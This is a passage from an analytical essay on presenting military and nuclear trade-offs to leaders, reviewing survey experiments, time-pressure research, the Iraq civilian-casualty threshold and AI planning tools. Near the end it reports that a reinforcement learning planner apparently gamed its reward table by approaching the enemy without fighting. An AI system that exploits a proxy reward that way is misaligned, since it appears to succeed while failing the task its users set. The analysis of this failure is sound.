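Coherence also takes time, so McDermott wants leaders to practice beforehand. She proposes a protocol that would require them to answer questions such as "What are your critical values?" before authorizing a nuclear launch, with training from decision analysts and perhaps AI simulations. Her main evidence is the success of checklists in hospitals. Those checklists reminded staff to do things everyone already agreed on, such as washing their hands, so their success is weak evidence that the protocol would help with questions the leader may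 not know how to answer. A more modest advantage of rehearsal is that a leader who finds out in an exercise that an ally is worth 40 deaths by one answer and 22 by another has weeks to think about the discrepancy.

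## Experiments on what people choose when trade-offs are displayed

A leader who has settled on exchange rates still has to apply them to the options presented. Someone who values an ally at 22 deaths should prefer the distant blockade to the escorted convoys, but can't choose it if the staff presents only the convoys. Researchers have tested whether people apply their exchange rates when they see the alternatives, and whether the alternatives shown change what people want.

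### Catching a recommendation that doesn't fit

*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) reports an early experiment in which people checked a robot's route for delivering a package inside a building. A good route was quick, had few expected collisions and stayed out of private areas. Each participant received a list of prices, such as one dollar per second of travel time, to treat as their own preferences. They then said whether the proposed route was the best one available. It was in half of the cases, and in the rest the program had planned the route using different priorities.

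All participants saw the route on a map, with its estimated time, collisions and intrusiveness. Half also saw one to three alternatives from the trade-off frontier. For each objective, the program looked for an efficient route that did noticeably better on it. These participants also read a short text with the gains and losses and the robot's judgment that the gains were not worth the losses.

If a staff recommended the convoys for the strait, this method would produce only one alternative, because no other plan has a lower risk of escalation or more allies than the convoys. The text might read, "The distant blockade would save 200 lives but raise the chance of escalation by five points and lose four allies."

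Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and excluded seven who failed basic checks. The other 99 judged three routes each. The odds of a correct answer were 3.8 times higher for those who saw alternatives, with a 95 percent interval of 2.03 to 7.12. The paper also describes these participants as 3.8 times more likely to be correct, which overstates the result because odds aren't probabilities. For a typical participant and question, its regression implies these chances of a correct answer:

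| | Without alternatives | With alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Route fits the preferences | 68% | 89% |
| Route doesn't fit | 44% | 75% |

Without alternatives, people judging a route that didn't fit were right slightly less than half the time. They were about as confident as when the route did fit, at roughly 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 4. A president who sees one plan might likewise feel no particular doubt when it reflects somebody else's priorities. Seeing alternatives raised confidence by about 0.4 points whether or not the route fit, though people who saw them still misjudged about a quarter of the routes that didn't fit.

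The experimenters supplied the preferences, so participants didn't have to do the hardest part of a leader's job. Participants could use a calculator, and the alternatives included the figures they needed for a comparison. The result therefore shows that people with clear exchange rates benefit from seeing rival plans, but not whether people know their own exchange rates or whether the explanatory text added anything to the figures.

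Showing a leader one alternative per objective can also leave out the best plan. Suppose a leader puts a weight of 0.6 on deaths and divides the rest between escalation and allies in the original ratio. This leader would rightly reject the convoys after seeing the blockade, but would not see the air strikes, which score higher than both.

Another approach is to let the user choose the comparison. *RADAR-X* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) describes a planning program, demonstrated with a fire chief in Arizona. The chief expects the plan to use both small and large fire engines and asks why it doesn't. The program's explanation is that its model doesn't allow the two to go out together. It can then show the nearest workable plan or which of the chief's requests conflict. The researchers chose not to rule out a workable plan just because it costs more than the program's own, since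 the user may have preferences that aren't in the program's model. A leader could use such a program to ask about the air strikes, but only after thinking of them, so it would work best alongside a list of options.

### Tables, charts and probabilities

The type of chart may matter less than its content. Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic (2018), in *Conceptual and Methodological Issues in Evaluating Multidimensional Visualizations for Decision Support*, had people choose holiday packages using parallel coordinates, a grid of scatter plots or a table-like display. They judged each choice by how well it matched the person's self-reported preferences. The three formats did about equally well on most measures, but people decided faster with the table. Self-reported preferences are unreliable, so this is a rough test of accuracy, but it gives staffs little reason to replace a plain table with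 a more elaborate display when there are only a few options.

In the *decoy effect*, also called the attraction effect, adding a dominated option, which nobody should choose, makes the option that dominates it more popular. *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2017) reported signs of this effect in tables and scatter plots, including plots with many options. In a follow-up, *Mitigating the Attraction Effect with Visualizations* (2019), Dimara, Bailly and colleagues found that highlighting the better options weakened the effect, and that letting people remove dominated points from the plot reduced it much more.

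In the strait example, the ground raid could act as a decoy. The blockade dominates the raid, so leaders who see both might rate the blockade higher than they would if they compared it only with the convoys. This is a reason to delete the raid, once the staff has checked that no column missing from the table would put it back on the frontier.

A display also has to express uncertainty, and many officials worry that a number such as "15 percent" sounds more certain than it is and will make leaders bolder. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this in survey experiments with national security professionals, reported in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*. Participants who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information than those who read verbal ones.

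This evidence is especially useful because the participants work in the field. The drop in support for risky action counts against the fear that numbers encourage recklessness, although less support isn't always better, since some risks are worth taking. Friedman and colleagues found that participants became more overconfident when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves as numbers, especially if they were already poor at estimating. The leader should therefore get numbers, and the analysts who supply them should get training and feedback.

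### Choosing between a ground war and a nuclear strike

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,957 American adults faced a choice that involved killing people, unlike the choices about routes and holidays. They read a fictional news story in which Iran has sunk an American aircraft carrier and US troops are fighting their way toward Tehran. The United States will eventually win, but more of its troops will die first. The president could instead drop a nuclear weapon on Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city, to end the war sooner. In the story, the Joint Chiefs send the president a report that estimates the deaths and doesn't recommend either course. Respondents therefore saw something like the advice a trade-off display is meant to provide.

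The death tolls varied between respondents. The strike would kill either 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians, and the ground war would kill between 100 and 40,000 more American troops. One version gave no figure for American deaths and mentioned political tensions at home instead. The table shows how many people preferred the strike when they saw only one version.

| Expected US military deaths in the ground war | Support for a strike killing 100,000 | Support for a strike killing 2 million |
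|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 21% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 25% |
| 8,000 | 36% | 32% |
| 20,000 | 46% | 36% |
| 40,000 | 50% | 36% |

In the first three rows, making the strike twenty times as deadly had almost no effect. With 100 American lives at stake, 23 percent of respondents would have killed 2 million civilians, or 20,000 for each soldier saved. Slovic and colleagues attribute this to psychic numbing. They argue that people judge such numbers more easily side by side, which is a good reason to show options together.

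Support also didn't depend only on the ratio of civilians killed to troops saved. Killing 100,000 civilians to save 1,000 troops had 26 percent support, while killing 2 million to save 20,000 had 36 percent, even though the ratio was 100 to 1 in both cases. These answers could be consistent if people also object to using a nuclear weapon at all, regardless of the number of deaths. Saving 20,000 troops may outweigh that objection when saving 1,000 does not. An analyst who scored only civilian and troop deaths would miss this objection.

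Two further versions of the survey tested how the presentation of lives saved affects support for a strike. In one, the strike reduced expected American deaths from 8,000 to zero, and in the other from 20,000 to 12,000, so both saved 8,000 troops. In the supplement to *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic and colleagues estimate a 98 percent probability that support was higher when losses fell to zero. They treat this as a bias, although a respondent could reasonably doubt the value of a strike that still leaves 12,000 expected American deaths. A briefing page should show both the remaining deaths and the number of lives saved, so that the leader can judge whether the remaining deaths should affect the choice.

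All of these answers date from September and October 2024, before the actual US strikes on Iran in February 2026, and people may answer differently now. Slovic and McDermott (2026) argue in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that the war has increased the risk of nuclear use.

### What happened when both strikes appeared

Later in the survey, respondents learned that the military had revised its plan. They then chose between the ground war, a strike killing 100,000 civilians and a strike killing 2 million. The figures below leave out the versions in which 12,000 troops would still die.

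| Strike shown first | Chose a strike at first | Chose either strike when both appeared | Chose the larger strike when both appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 32.2% | 4.0% |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 40.0% | 5.1% |

Support for using a nuclear weapon rose by more than 12 percentage points among people who had first seen the larger strike. One respondent called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain". Slovic and colleagues think it became more acceptable because it looked so much better than the larger one.

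Consistent preferences are a simpler explanation for part of the rise. Somebody who would kill 100,000 people to end the war, but not 2 million, should reject the larger strike and then accept the smaller one. In the group first offered only the smaller strike, 31.6 percent accepted it, compared with 27.6 percent in the group first offered only the larger one. Consistent preferences would therefore produce a rise of about four points.

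That leaves about eight points to explain. Comparing the two groups' final answers gives nearly the same difference, 7.8 points (40.0 percent against 32.2 percent). The 95 percent interval runs from about 4 to 12 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

But by then both groups had the same three options in front of them and differed only in what they had seen and answered earlier, so the final display alone can't explain the difference. People who had just thought about 2 million deaths may have found 100,000 small. They may also have felt that the military had listened to their objection and made a concession. In the other group, some people who had already refused to kill 100,000 people may have rejected the same strike again to stay consistent.

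A third group that saw all three options from the start would help separate these explanations, but the experiment didn't have one. Slovic and colleagues report that the smaller strike was about 46 percentage points more popular among people who said it was important that 100,000 deaths were better than 2 million. However, they asked about this after people had chosen, so some respondents may have been justifying a decision made for other reasons.

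The order of the offers therefore deserves as much attention as their number. An adviser could propose an extreme strike, wait for the leader to refuse, and then propose a smaller one that the leader would have refused if it had come first. Slovic and colleagues warn that advisers could manipulate leaders, "consciously or not", through the options they present.

### Why this wasn't a decoy effect

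In 2025, before the paper came out, Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* called the result a decoy effect and compared it to movie theater popcorn pricing. The final paper rejects that label for the group that started with the larger strike, although its supplement still uses it. A decoy has to be worse than the option it promotes, but the option added for that group was the better of the two strikes.

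The group that started with the smaller strike provides the proper test of a decoy effect. Its new option would save the same number of troops and kill twenty times as many civilians, so the smaller strike dominated it on the figures in the story. A decoy should have increased support for the smaller strike, but that support fell from 31.6 to 28.2 percent, and total support for a strike barely changed. Daniel Post, a co-author of the paper and former nuclear strike adviser, told Scientific American that just listing different options could make nuclear use more likely, but this happened in only one of the two groups.

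The total changed little, but some people switched in each direction. Of the people who had first seen the smaller strike, 39 switched from the ground war to that strike, and 36 switched from the strike to the ground war. Some of those 36 wrote that they no longer wanted to kill civilians at all. Seeing the two strikes together seems to have made the deaths more real to them.

Another 45 people moved from the smaller strike to the larger one. Nearly three-quarters of them scored high on an index of punitive attitudes, which included support for the death penalty and agreement that some people deserve to suffer. In *To 'use or not to use' nuclear weapons*, Karlsson-Larsson, Slovic and colleagues (2025) also found that people's reasoning was related to such attitudes and to the option they chose.

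Some of these respondents may have seen killing more Iranians as a benefit. The larger strike was a dominated option only because the analyst's table did not include revenge as an objective, and most governments would rightly refuse to include it.

### Fewer deaths and more nuclear use

Slovic and colleagues present the rise in support for a nuclear strike as a danger. Their data also show that people who had first seen the larger strike mostly abandoned it once they had a less deadly alternative. Weighting each option's expected civilian deaths by the share of people who chose it gives an average for each group.

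| Strike shown first | Average civilian deaths implied at first | Average when both strikes appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 32,000 | 108,000 |
| 2 million deaths | 551,000 | 138,000 |

For people who started with the larger strike, adding the smaller one reduced the average by three-quarters but made nuclear use more common. That is an improvement for someone who cares only about the civilians in this war, though not for someone who wants above all to keep nuclear weapons unused.

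Most people presumably care about both, so there is a flip point. Any nuclear strike might lead to further deaths by provoking retaliation or encouraging other governments to use these weapons later. If those extra deaths averaged about 3.3 million per strike, they would cancel the lives saved by the smaller option. Survey percentages aren't the probabilities that a president would choose each strike, so the 3.3 million figure shouldn't guide policy. But the calculation does show that the disagreement is about how much harm comes from breaking the precedent.

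Adding the larger strike left nuclear use almost unchanged but more than tripled the average number of deaths, because 4 percent of people chose it and it would kill 2 million.

*Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026) quotes Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, as writing that the department is increasing the nuclear options available to the president, to deter attacks and to respond to them. The survey suggests that the new options, if they are less destructive, could make a nuclear response less deadly and more likely. It can't show whether they would also deter an attack, which is much of the argument for having them.

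Presidents may not choose as the public does, because they have advisers and far more information and would bear responsibility for the result. Public opinion can still influence them indirectly. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use* (2025) describes an experiment with British parliamentarians and with government employees in the United States and Britain. Participants became more willing to endorse the first use of nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear country when they learned that the public supported it. A column for public support on a briefing page could therefore change the decision, so staff should include one only if the leader wants public opinion to count.

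### Listing the choice not to launch

Every respondent in the Iran survey could choose the ground war. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, tested what happens when people aren't told that a president can decline to launch. She showed one group only nuclear options with different death tolls, and showed another group those options plus the option not to launch. More people chose not to launch when that option was listed, she told Scientific American. Some of them would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths.

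Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente describe the same pattern in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*. Many people choose the option when it is explicit, but most choose some form of retaliation when it is missing. *Charting a Path* lists the study, by Weiner, Slovic and three colleagues, as a manuscript titled "Choosing to use nuclear weapons". The public descriptions don't give the size of the effect.

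Weiner concludes that people who wanted to refuse didn't have the presence of mind to ask for another option. That conclusion depends on whether the survey let them refuse. If the form offered only three options, all nuclear strikes, anyone who wanted none of them still had to pick one. A president can always say no out loud. The effect on a president could therefore be much smaller than on a survey respondent, unless stress and the authority of the people in the room make speaking up just as hard.

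Even so, the case for listing the option depends little on the size of the effect, because an extra row has almost no downside and a leader who wants to launch can ignore it. Weiner wants the choice not to launch to have "equal visual and audio support" in the briefing. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente would put "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page as the strikes and in the same format, together with credible non-nuclear responses.

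Slovic and colleagues recommend that every menu of nuclear options also include genuine non-nuclear ones. This is sensible, but it wouldn't have prevented the result that worried them, because support for a nuclear strike reached 40 percent even though the ground war was on the same list.

### Laying out the briefing page

For the strait, these experiments favor a plain table with five rows, one for each of the four plans on the frontier and one for taking no military action. All five should have the same columns, including the chance that the strait reopens, and the probabilities should be numbers. The ground raid should go on a separate sheet with the reason it was removed, so that it is less likely to act as a decoy but the leader can still bring it back.

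A staff that recommends the convoys should say so, then show what each of the other plans would gain and lose relative to them. The robot experiment is more direct evidence for this than for handing over a table without comment. If the staff had hundreds of plans, one alternative per objective would be enough, but with only four on the frontier, it should show them all.

The leader should ideally see all the plans before rejecting any, but in a crisis new plans may arrive as events change. When one does, the staff could first ask whether the leader would accept it if it were the only military option and the alternative were inaction. They would then show it beside the plans the leader has already refused. No experiment has tested this exact procedure. Judging an option alone also has a drawback, since the survey respondents hardly distinguished 100,000 deaths from 2 million when they did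 so. But by asking about the plan both ways, the staff would at least learn whether the leader's approval depends on the comparison.

A leader's confidence isn't proof that the page has worked, because people in the robot experiment were just as confident about routes that didn't fit. Staffs would learn more by asking the leader what the chosen plan gives up compared with the runner-up. A leader who picks the convoys should be able to answer that they are likely to lead to 200 more deaths than the blockade.

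## Experiments and simulations under time pressure

A briefing page that works well in a planning office may be useless to a leader who has ten minutes to decide. The time available for decisions about military force varies widely, and it largely determines which methods a staff can use.

Missile defense allows the least time to decide. If a ship's radar detects an incoming missile 30 kilometers away, flying at 300 meters per second, the crew has 100 seconds. A nuclear *launch under attack*, in which a country fires its missiles before incoming ones destroy them, gives a president about 15 minutes. A strike on a fleeting target, such as an enemy leader who may soon leave a building, may allow a few hours. Military interventions usually allow much more time. According to a National Security Archive chronology, President Bush told his defense secretary on November 21, 2001, to begin planning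 for war with Iraq. The invasion began sixteen months later.

| Decision | Typical time | Methods that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defense | Seconds to minutes | A firing rule set in advance |
| Launch under attack | Up to about 15 minutes | A one-page table prepared in advance, which includes waiting |
| Strike on a fleeting target | Minutes to hours | Exchange rates set in advance, a quick estimate of deaths, one or two flip points |
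| Intervention | Weeks to months | Full value elicitation, a frontier display, sensitivity analysis and an outside check |

Computing is rarely the obstacle. Once the table for the strait exists, a laptop can find all its flip points in less than a second. It takes far longer to estimate the deaths and the chance of escalation, and to ask the leader enough questions to get reliable weights.

### What deadlines do to a choice

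The best-known experiments on deadlines are in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1988), by John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson. People chose between gambles on a computer that hid each figure until they moved the cursor to it, so the researchers could see what they looked at, in what order and for how long. With a 25-second deadline, people mainly sped up and became somewhat more selective about what they read. With 15 seconds, they also concentrated on the most important figures and changed their method. They weighed gambles one at a time less often and compared all the gambles on a single feature more often.

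Switching to a simpler decision rule can be sensible when time is short. In a computer simulation, Payne and his colleagues gave several decision rules a limited number of mental steps, such as reading a number or comparing two. Weighing everything was the most accurate method without a limit, but under tight limits several simple rules were more accurate than a full weighing that ran out of time.

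The strait case shows why. Suppose a leader uses the original weights to score the five plans one at a time, in random order, and takes the best one found when time runs out. With time for only one plan, the average score is 0.513. A leader who ignores the weights and picks the plan with the fewest deaths would choose the air strikes, which score 0.555, better by the equivalent of 84 lives. With time to score two plans, the first leader averages 0.582 and does better than the one who only counts deaths.

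Deleting the ground raid changes this result. Scoring just one randomly chosen plan from the remaining four gives an average of 0.569, which beats the simple rule. Removing dominated options is therefore more valuable when time is short. The order of plans on the page also matters more, because a leader who runs out of time after the first row will choose whatever the staff put there.

Under another simple rule, *elimination by aspects*, a leader considers one objective at a time and discards every option that misses a cutoff. With the earlier limits of 500 deaths and six allies, the leader would choose the strikes with escorts after two steps. If the leader made up those limits on the spot, this choice is worse than the convoys by the equivalent of 150 lives under the original weights.

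Later work supports the general pattern. In *Inferences Under Time Pressure* (2008), Jörg Rieskamp and Ulrich Hoffrage found that a rule that considers one cue at a time best predicted people's judgments under high time pressure. The stakes in these experiments were small, the deadlines were seconds long, and the participants had no advisers. A president would have staff to do the arithmetic, but would also be much more frightened. The experiments are better evidence that people will simplify than evidence of how a president would do it. Given the prominence effect, a president would probably look first at national security.

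More information may make it harder to decide well under time pressure. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current AI systems could speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis. If a leader only has time to read six charts, providing sixty doesn't help, and it gives influence to whoever decides which six come first.

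### Fifteen minutes as president

The *Nuclear Biscuit* is a virtual reality simulation that puts participants in the president's place during a nuclear attack. Sharon Weiner designed it with Moritz Kütt of the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg (IFSH). After being sworn in, the participant learns that early warning systems have detected missiles heading for the United States, and must decide whether to launch American ground-based missiles before they are destroyed. The participant can choose among three retaliatory strikes, with predicted deaths ranging from 5 to 45 million, according to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*.

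Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which helped produce the simulation, reports that Weiner and Kütt collected data from September to December 2021. They recruited Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington to learn which retaliatory options people considered valid and what information and advice mattered to them. The full window is 15 minutes, but Riles puts the time left to decide at seven or eight minutes in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, an interview with Weiner.

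Riles reports that two-thirds of participants launched nuclear weapons, often escalating the conflict, even when they had heard that the warning might be a false alarm. According to Weiner, people in a crisis fall back on familiar language and institutional habits, and so protect military assets instead of putting human survival first. In a seminar abstract from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, she and Kütt conclude that the results cast doubt on the assumption that a president would respond rationally to an incoming strike.

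The public summaries don't give the number of participants, so the precision of the two-thirds figure is unclear. If 20 out of 30 people launched, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49 to 81 percent. If 200 out of 300 did, the range would be about 61 to 72 percent. The data deposit *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025) contains transcripts of the simulation and the interviews afterwards, set for release in December 2025. Other researchers can use these to check the count and the participants' reasoning.

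Even with a large sample, showing that the deadline caused the launches would require a comparison group with the same warning, the same options and an hour to think. Some participants may have launched because they believed that a country must retaliate, and they might have done so even with a week to decide. Others may have picked a strike because the page listed only strikes, a problem Weiner tested separately in her survey on listing the choice not to launch.

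The study raises a difficulty for trade-off displays. Participants saw the predicted deaths, in millions, and most still launched. Showing deaths may not be enough if the page doesn't also show the chance of a false alarm and what the country would lose by waiting. Researchers could test this by giving half the participants such a page the day before and asking them to settle their exchange rates overnight.

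### Settling the trade-offs beforehand

If people simplify under pressure, a leader can weigh difficult trade-offs before a crisis. In *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Slovic and colleagues want leaders to train in advance to understand and weigh the consequences of a nuclear decision, because without such training, they think, people construct their preferences in the moment. A leader could prepare standing exchange rates between objectives, trade-off frontiers for likely crises, or thresholds that trigger an action or a referral.

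Standing exchange rates are the most flexible. Suppose the leader settled months ago on 15 deaths per point of escalation risk and 40 per ally. During the crisis, the staff brings in a new plan for the strait, with 300 expected deaths, an 18 percent chance of escalation and six allies. Compared with the convoys, it has 300 fewer expected deaths, but it adds eight points of escalation risk, equivalent to 120 deaths, and loses three allies, equivalent to another 120. An aide could explain in half a minute that the new plan is better by the equivalent of 60 lives, and stays better unless an ally is worth more than 60 deaths.

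A staff prepares frontiers by working out the best plans for many versions of a crisis. If five facts matter, such as whether a neighbor's ports are open, and each has three possible values, there are 243 versions. A computer may work through them overnight. When the crisis comes, the staff looks up the closest version and updates the figures. The leader can rehearse only a handful of versions, so the exercises should cover the ones where the choice is hardest.

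Thresholds suit decisions that leave no time for a conversation. Suppose an object approaching a warship is either a missile that would kill 50 sailors or an airliner with 200 people aboard. Let *q* be the probability that it is a missile, and assume that the ship's defenses never miss. Holding fire leads to 50*q* expected deaths, and firing leads to 200(1 − *q*). Firing leads to fewer deaths when

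50*q* > 200(1 − *q*), or *q* > 0.8

If the government gives one sailor's death the same weight as two passengers' deaths, the confidence threshold for firing falls to 67 percent. An engineer who sets the ship's software to fire at 70 percent confidence has therefore made a political judgment about how to weigh those deaths, perhaps without knowing it.

These numbers will matter more as militaries automate. *Untying the OODA Loop* (White, 2026), a US Army War College article, describes systems that forecast an event and act as soon as their confidence passes a set level. White wants commanders to set strict confidence thresholds, stress-test the algorithms and install automatic circuit-breakers before fighting starts. Political leaders should approve the thresholds too, at least where a mistake could kill civilians or start a war.

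### The thirty-death rule in Iraq

The United States used a threshold of this kind during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Air commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any planned strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians, according to *U.S. Attacked Iraqi Defenses Starting in 2002* (Gordon, 2003), a New York Times report based on a briefing by and interview with the air war commander, Lieutenant General Michael Moseley. Commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes, and all were approved.

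Some later accounts give a different figure. Common Dreams' *How Many Civilian Deaths Are Acceptable* (2009) quotes a question in which Senator John Kerry cited the same newspaper report but put the threshold at 50 deaths. The report gave 30 as the number of deaths and 50 as the number of strikes, so Kerry's figure is probably the number of strikes. Human Rights Watch, which investigated the air war, also gives 30, though it refers to casualties instead of deaths. Kerry asked whether the policy still applied in Afghanistan, but the published record of the hearing has "(DELETED)" in place of the Pentagon's answer.

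The record of more than 50 approvals and no refusals doesn't show how many strikes the rule prevented, because officers who knew about it could cancel or change a plan before asking. The journalist Andrew Cockburn called approval from higher authority "pretty much pro forma", in a passage quoted by Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing*. But a senior official at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, told Human Rights Watch that planners had discarded many targets and reduced the expected harm at many others. This left 24 to 28 targets with high expected civilian casualties, which they briefed all the way to President Bush, and they struck 20 of them.

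The rule seems to have worked better for planned targets than for fleeting ones. Staffs estimated civilian casualties for planned targets months ahead, using software that accounted for the weapon, angle of attack and time of day. Human Rights Watch found that this process mostly worked well. Major General Stanley McChrystal of the Joint Staff described a much faster review for fleeting targets, in which every target had to fit criteria that planners had worked out beforehand.

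The main failure was the 50 US strikes on Iraqi leaders, which killed none of their intended targets. Human Rights Watch counted 42 civilian deaths in just four of those strikes. A Defense Department source told its investigators that Central Command hadn't made adequate casualty estimates for all the leadership strikes because it thought there wasn't time. Without adequate estimates, a threshold of 30 expected deaths can't reliably protect civilians.

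Better casualty estimates wouldn't have made the intelligence more accurate. Many of the strikes relied on satellite phone locations that were accurate only to within 100 meters, so the caller could have been anywhere in an area of 31,400 square meters. The first strike of the war hit a farm where a source had reported that Saddam Hussein was in a bunker, but Moseley later said there was no bunker. A table for that decision should have included a column for the chance of hitting the right person and a flip point, the chance below which the strike was no longer worth the expected deaths.

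The threshold also applied to each strike separately, so ten strikes with 29 expected deaths each would add up to 290 without going to the defense secretary. If the figures for the approved strikes were averages, Rumsfeld accepted over 1,500 expected civilian deaths by approving more than 50 strikes above the threshold one at a time. A rule with a running total would have forced him, or the president, to consider that number.

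It could also have required a review after repeated failures. If planners believed that a leadership strike had a one-in-four chance of success, the chance of ten misses in a row was 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 percent, so ten misses would have been a good reason to stop and question the intelligence. But such a review depends on knowing that the strikes missed, and a Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that the process for assessing them was "broken" and couldn't keep up with the fighting.

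### When the crisis doesn't match the preparation

Leaders' peacetime preferences may change in a crisis. *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War*, a Georgetown journal article, argues that emotions and cognitive biases can distort nuclear decisions and make escalation more likely. Weiner told Scientific American that people in a crisis forget what they had told themselves to remember. If so, a president may forget answers given in peacetime, or remember them but no longer agree with them.

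A leader's peacetime answer may be wrong. A leader who has never ordered a strike may not know how much an ally's support will matter, and an election or a betrayal can change what a government wants. But anger is a poor reason to change an exchange rate, so the page can show the leader how large the change is. Suppose the leader now wants the air strikes from the original table. If an ally is still worth 40 deaths, they rank first only if a point of escalation risk is worth less than 10 deaths. An aide could point out that the leader said 15 in March and ask what has changed. The leader can still order the air strikes, but has to notice the change.

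Another objection is that the crisis won't be one of the 243 that the staff prepared. Exchange rates would still be more useful than finished plans, because they can apply to plans that nobody had imagined. But the leader may value an ally more as war gets closer, so the staff should ask for the exchange rates at two or three levels of danger and record the range of outcomes in which the answers apply. If a crisis falls outside that range, the staff should ask again, even if there's time for only one question.

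A crisis that closely matches a version the staff has already analyzed can be more dangerous than one that matches none, because a staff under pressure has a strong reason to treat the two as the same and reuse the finished work. Naming one officer whose only job is to list the differences would help.

The Iraq rule illustrates the remaining objection, that a threshold meant to force careful review can turn into routine permission. Officers may treat anything below the threshold as approved in advance, while the official who reviews strikes above it may get used to approving them. An expiry date would make leaders reconsider the threshold, and regular reports of requests, refusals and actual deaths would let them see whether it was working. The threshold should also depend on what the strike would achieve. The rule sent a strike expected to kill thirty people to the same office on the same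 terms whether the target was a missile about to be launched or a phone that may belong to a minister, though those deaths might be defensible only in the first case.

### Rules that buy time

A government can also try to extend the deadline. Slovic and colleagues recommend deliberate "friction", including checklists and independent challenges. Daniel Post, the former nuclear strike adviser, makes a narrower proposal in *Risky Business*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative. He suggests that the rules could require the president to consult the cabinet, military advisers and the National Security Council when a nuclear decision isn't urgent. He sees little benefit in letting a president decide alone in such cases.

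This would cover a choice like the one in the Iran survey, where the president could use a nuclear weapon to avoid further American deaths in a ground war, but not a response to an incoming attack. Even in an attack, the 15-minute limit applies only to launching the land-based missiles before they are hit. A president who waits may lose those missiles but can still retaliate with the ones on submarines, and will know by then whether the attack was real. A page that lists "wait, and respond later if the attack is real" shows the leader that the deadline doesn't apply to every option. Relatedly, Weiner asks why people treat the present mix of nuclear forces as inevitable. A country without vulnerable land-based missiles would have much less reason to hurry.

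Waiting for certainty may let a fleeting target escape or a ship be sunk. The staff can include the expected loss from waiting in the table. In Iraq, it would have been the chance that a strike would kill the intended leader, multiplied by the value of his death. None of the 50 strikes killed its intended target, so the United States would have lost very little by taking longer over them.

### Generating plans within six hours

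AI might relieve the time pressure by producing plans faster. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point for leaders of small units, who may have only a few hours to plan. The prototype copies positions and routes from the Army's existing planning software into a combat simulator and either plays out the leader's plan or searches for a better one. Corbett set a six-hour limit for an answer.

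Simulating a plan worked in a simple case, where one squad followed a route through a model of a training village in California. The simulated soldiers couldn't take cover in buildings or call in artillery, so the result would be a rough guide at best, but it could still help a leader estimate how long the movement would take.

Corbett's search for a better plan did not work. He used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions at random and learns to repeat those that earn rewards. The program had to destroy an enemy squad of about ten soldiers with a squad of the same size. He ran the training five times with different settings, on a desktop computer costing $4,000 to $5,000. Each run finished within four hours, but none produced a plan that met his standard for success. In three of the five runs, the squad neither killed nor lost anyone.

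Corbett thinks the program settled too early on a mediocre solution. His reward table may help explain why.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Enemy squad destroyed | +5 |
| Own squad destroyed | −5 |
| Each enemy soldier killed | +0.45 |
| Each of its own soldiers killed | −0.50 |
| Each decision that moves closer to the enemy | +0.002 |

Destroying ten enemy soldiers without a loss earns 9.5 points. But an attempt can last 5,000 steps, so a squad that approached the enemy at every step could earn up to 10 points without firing a shot. In one of the runs without any deaths, the average reward was 8.2, and approaching is the only positive reward in the table that could have produced it. The program seems to have learned to approach the enemy without fighting.

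The table also sets a trade-off between casualties, with one friendly death cancelling out about 1.1 enemy deaths. A plan that destroys the enemy squad but loses nine of ten friendly soldiers scores about 5 points before any reward for movement, while staying out of the fight scores about zero. Many lieutenants would choose to stay out. The table has no entry for civilians, although the setting is a village.

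Corbett hasn't yet tested the system with military leaders. He plans to measure whether it saves them time and mental effort, and to try methods that start from the leader's own plan instead of random movements. Starting from the leader's plan may well be faster, but the search could also end too close to it, as happened to the people who improved a given production schedule step by step.

Training time is the main problem for sensitivity analysis. Changing a weight in a fixed table of plans takes an instant, but here the weights are part of the training, so a leader has to retrain the program to see what it would recommend if friendly deaths counted twice as much. Corbett's five runs together took about 17 hours. With one such computer and six hours, a unit could test one set of weights, or perhaps two, so it would have to train the other versions before the mission began.

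## What happened when governments used these methods

Corbett's planner had a forerunner in the Pentagon. In April 1979, Decisions and Designs, Inc., a consulting firm in Virginia, installed a desktop computer with two crisis decision aids in the Joint Operations Division of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The firm had received funding from the Pentagon's research agency since 1972 and had already applied these methods to treaty talks, oil policy and export controls. Much of the information about this work comes from the firm's own reports, which are better evidence of what its analysts did than of how much they helped.

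### How the crisis aids worked

*Decision Template Concept* (Kelly and Gulick, 1979) describes two aids designed for different deadlines. R-SCREEN was for officers with about an hour and little training. It held ready-made lists of criteria for common kinds of crisis, such as a show of force, and the officer scored and weighted each option on them. It then compared the top two options and listed the inputs that most favored each, which is close to the layout that worked best in the robot experiment.

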